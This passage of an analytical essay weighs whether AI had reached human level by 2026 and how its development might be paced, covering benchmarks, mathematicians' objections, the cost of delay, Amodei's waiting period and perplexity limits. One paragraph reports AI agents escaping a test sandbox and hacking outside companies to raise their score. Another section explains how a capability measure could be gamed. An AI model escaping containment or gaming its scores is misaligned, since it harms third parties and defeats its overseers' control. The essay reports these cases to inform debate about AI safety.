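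Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have learned from far less text, and would still learn and reason better. Today's models are trained on tens of thousands of times as many words as anyone hears or reads while growing up. Needing so much text matters a great deal for jobs with few examples to learn from, but less for jobs a model can already do, since employers rarely care how much a worker had to read to learn the job.

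Ben Goertzel, who had used Astra, said that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is a reasonable argument that Astra falls short of superintelligence, but a strange one that it falls short of human level, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would have reached human level by most people's standards. The objection works against human-level AI only if he means that Astra can do some of the things he can do but not the creative ones.

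### Passed, failed and not run

| Test | What a machine must do | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Fool 30% of questioners for five minutes | Passed: GPT-4.5 did so in 2025 |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Arguably passed by earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | Passed with one harness (99.9%), not with the standard one (62.7%) |
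| *A Definition of AGI* | Match a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Failed: GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects to a client's standard | Failed: Fable 5 completed 15.8% |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | Meet the standard for an employee | Failed by all six models |
| Employment test | Do most jobs, including physical ones | Failed |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Succeed at eight out of ten | Undecided: the bet runs to the end of 2027 |
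| Levels of AGI | Reach a given level on most non-physical tasks | Not run: no agreed tasks |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | Not run on Astra |
| Robot student test | Enrol at a university and earn a degree | Not run on Astra |

Most of the tests that machines have passed are short and take place in text or on a screen. Passing the Lovelace test may mean less than its inventors hoped. They wanted evidence of originality, but engineers can rarely explain a particular output of a neural network from its design, even when the output is dull.

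A machine's developers can prepare for any test whose form they know. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* suggests avoiding this with a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge invents the tasks and reveals nothing beforehand. For example, a judge might train the machine for a call-centre job, then have it take calls and respond to feedback. This is closer to what Nilsson wanted than any test in the table, because it would measure whether a machine can learn a job nobody prepared it for.

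Much of the remaining disagreement is about which human a machine has to match. The Remote Labor Index compares each agent's work with 240 professional projects, each done by a specialist in that kind of project, and no single person could do them all. An adult chosen at random would probably complete well under Fable 5's 15.8%, since most people can't design jewellery in 3D, edit an animation or draw up a floor plan. Fable 5 may therefore already exceed human level on this test if that means an average adult's present skills, but it is far below the combined skills of all those professionals.

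Such a comparison leaves out the average adult's advantage in learning. Given a few years and a good teacher, many people could learn to do one of those jobs properly, and would keep improving with practice. Nilsson's emphasis on teachable systems therefore matters more now than it did in 2005. Current models start with far more skills than any new recruit, but as long as they can't keep what they learn at work, they may remain worse at the particular job an employer needs done.

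Whether an uneven machine counts as human-level also depends on how one combines its strengths and weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The phrase describes the model well, but the model counts as AGI only if brilliance at mathematics can make up for a cluttered chart. It may qualify if one averages its scores, but not if every ability must reach a minimum.

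OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition neglects care and ethical judgement. Still, it is one of the few definitions that can be tested against evidence, since it is close to Nilsson's. Astra is not AGI by that standard, because neither it nor its successor could meet one small organisation's requirements for office work, and neither can wash dishes or repair an engine. The definition is clear enough to show that Brockman and Huang spoke too soon, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term.

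## Adequate for what purpose

People can judge the pace of AI without settling whether Astra is AGI, but they have to say what they want from AI. A mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true, a patient waiting for a cure and an engineer who has to keep AI agents under control can reasonably reach different verdicts on the same year of progress.

### Science and understanding

On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas of mathematics. But they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for their real goal, understanding, and they think AI companies are harming mathematics by racing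 to solve famous problems as benchmarks.

Famous problems used to be a good proxy because nobody could solve one without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. A machine can now produce the proof before anyone has the ideas. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the first version of the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 17 million lines of computer code with no ordinary paper to explain it. Reading it at 1,000 lines a day would take more than 46 years. A program had checked every step, so mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before they knew why. Within about a week, other people had rewritten the proof in roughly 76,000 lines, which would take eleven weeks to read at the same speed, and readable explanations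 were starting to appear.

The medalists also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems their teachers choose. They object that companies rush to announce results without isolating the new ideas or crediting earlier work.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that a mathematical truth has value even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and one famous classification runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He compares solving hard problems to finding longitude at sea, which once occupied some of the best scientific minds. Satellites now do it for anyone with a phone, and nobody regrets losing the skill.

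Nguyen's argument works well for results that people can use without understanding them. A faster way to multiply large tables of numbers saves time whether or not the user knows why it works. The argument works less well for the Riemann hypothesis, because most mathematicians already believed it and many had published theorems that assume it. The proof made those theorems secure, which is a real gain, but the main thing mathematicians had lacked was an explanation of why the hypothesis is true.

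In the other reply, Levent Doğan agrees with the medalists that mathematics is about understanding. But he points out that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades by counting papers and citations. The AI companies adopted a measure of success the profession already used.

### Cures, wealth and the cost of delay

A patient can benefit from a cure even if nobody understands how a machine found it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but he also gives a personal reason for speed. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

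The losses from delay could be enormous. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI eventually leads to treatments that prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean five million more deaths. Someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases might put the figure at 30 million, about half of all deaths. The world also produces more than $110 trillion of goods and services a year, so if AI raised output by a tenth, a year's delay would cost over $11 trillion in lost income.

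People usually want to delay AI in order to make it safer, so we can ask how much safer it would have to become. Suppose the danger is a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive. A delay then saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

lives lost to the delay ÷ 8 billion.

| Delay | Needed reduction in risk, if AI would save 5 million lives a year | Needed reduction in risk, if AI would save 30 million lives a year |
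|---|---|---|
| 75 days | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 year | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 270 |
| 10 years | 1 in 160 | 1 in 27 |

On these assumptions, a short delay is easy to justify but a long one can be very hard to. Someone who puts the total risk at 2% and expects AI to save 30 million lives a year should reject a ten-year delay even if it removed the risk entirely. Over those ten years, 300 million people would die whom AI would have saved, which is about 1 in 27 of everyone alive, or nearly 4%.

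The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would favour caution. It also assumes that delaying AI by a year delays every cure by a year. Many cures would probably arrive less than a year late, because new drugs spend years in clinical trials and a better model can't make patients recover faster. But a delay might not reduce the risk at all, for example if it let a less careful developer catch up.

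### Whether oversight keeps up

To judge whether the pace is safe, people have to compare how fast AI gains abilities with how fast they learn to understand and oversee it. A new ability that helps patients can also make the world less safe if oversight hasn't improved.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

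On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* initially counted 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists. They warned that as AI automates more AI research, its abilities may grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Their only request, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to use these tools, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

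People who build AI need a government to help them slow down because competition puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing whatever its rival does, because racing can win the market if the rival slows down and keeps the company from falling behind if the rival races. They therefore end up in a race that neither wanted. An agreement that outsiders can enforce removes the advantage of racing.

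By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was saying that no company could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his reason, that none had done well enough at monitoring AI or at alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend).

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law for the leading companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside each company, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei also wants a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

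Suppose a company needs m days to build a much stronger model and then has to wait w days. It can complete

365 ÷ (m + w)

rounds of improvement in a year. If m is 180, a wait of 75 days reduces the number from 2.0 to 1.4. If AI has sped up the research so much that m is only 30, the same wait reduces it from 12 to 3.5. However small m becomes, the company can never complete more than 365 ÷ w rounds, which is between four and six a year. The rule would therefore make a modest difference while people do most of the research and a very large one if machines take over.

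It doesn't limit how much stronger each model may be, though, and nobody knows whether 75 days is long enough to find a model's problems. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks it is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI.

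### Limits based on perplexity

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would need adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. To apply these limits, companies need a way to measure how capable a model is. Pachocki (2026) had suggested such a measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

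Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about what comes next in a text. Researchers give the model a passage it hasn't seen before and, for each word, record the probability it had assigned to that word. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.)

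Pachocki argues that most of what developers do amounts to harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so perplexity tracks the source of a model's abilities. It has also stayed useful while models have outgrown one benchmark after another. But he admits several problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and a score of 4, for example, doesn't show whether a model can break into a bank. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, since some of what people write is unpredictable, and the measure also misses advances that come after pretraining.

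Kaplan took up that last problem in his reply on December 4. Companies measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap equals about 19 months of progress at the usual rate, and a limit on perplexity would not have detected any of it. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which creates its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the time the limit was meant to provide to find better ways to train models.

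Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure. Their example is a model that never uses the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 4, and its developer trains it to give any word containing a Z a probability of one in 10²⁰. If one word in a hundred contains a Z, the model's measured perplexity rises to about 6.3, although it is almost exactly as useful and as dangerous as before. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing and could work as one part of a larger set of rules.

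Even a perfect measure of ability would be incomplete, because safety also depends on how well people oversee AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people oversee the actions of the company's AI agents, how much of its research AI does, and how it divides up its computing power. Oversight is harder to quantify than perplexity, but it is closer to what people need to know. Anthropic has an interest in reporting good figures about itself, so the value of those figures will depend on the outside evaluators it plans to let in.

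### The case against slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by putting smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Dave Karpf is much friendlier to regulation but distrusts Amodei for a similar reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written after Amodei's first essay, he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

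The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford risk assessments and audits more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would set the leader back considerably, because the company with the strongest model has the most to gain from using it to build the next. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Karpf's worry still stands, because even good rules need someone other than the interested party who proposed them to enforce them.

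Fear of China is a more serious obstacle. Suppose American companies are a year ahead and wait 75 days four times in a year. If Chinese companies don't slow down, the waits could use up ten months of the lead. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as by restricting chip exports.

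Lifland starts from the same rivalry but reaches a different conclusion. If making AI safe takes many years and the American lead is much shorter, the United States can't slow down for long enough on its own. He wants it to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown for both countries. If China refused, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing. How people respond to competition with China depends largely on how long they think it will take to make AI safe. Those who see little danger have no reason to give up any of the lead. Those who expect the work to take a few months can support Amodei's waits, but those who expect it to take a decade need a treaty.

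### Too slow in 2006 and too fast in 2026

The impatient researchers of 2006 were thinking about how far machines still were from human level. They didn't need to worry about whether oversight was keeping up with a program that could only play chess. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were thinking about how far AI's abilities might outrun people's control. McCarthy could be right that the field was a long way from its goal after fifty years, and the signatories could be right that it is now moving too fast to be safe. One person can hold both views, as Amodei does in wanting cures as soon as possible while also wanting to slow the models that might find them.

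McCarthy, like the mathematicians and AI employees of 2026, complained about a lack of understanding. In 2006 the missing theory looked like the reason for slow progress. Machines have since become capable without it, and people now cite the same gap as a reason to slow down.

The change also shows in what Dartmouth chose to discuss. In 2006 the Pentagon's research agency wanted to know whether the problems of 1955 had turned out easier or harder than people expected. For the seventieth-anniversary conference, on October 29–31, 2026, Dartmouth asked where AI improves human judgement, where it should never replace that judgement, and what people lose because of it. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the conference, as it had in 1956.

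The organisers' choice of questions suggests what worries people, but it isn't evidence that they are right to worry. The older question is also still discussed at Dartmouth. Its *Signature Events* page lists a September 2026 lecture by David Mumford on what language models might still be missing before they can act with agency. Mumford had called logic brittle at AI@50, twenty years earlier.
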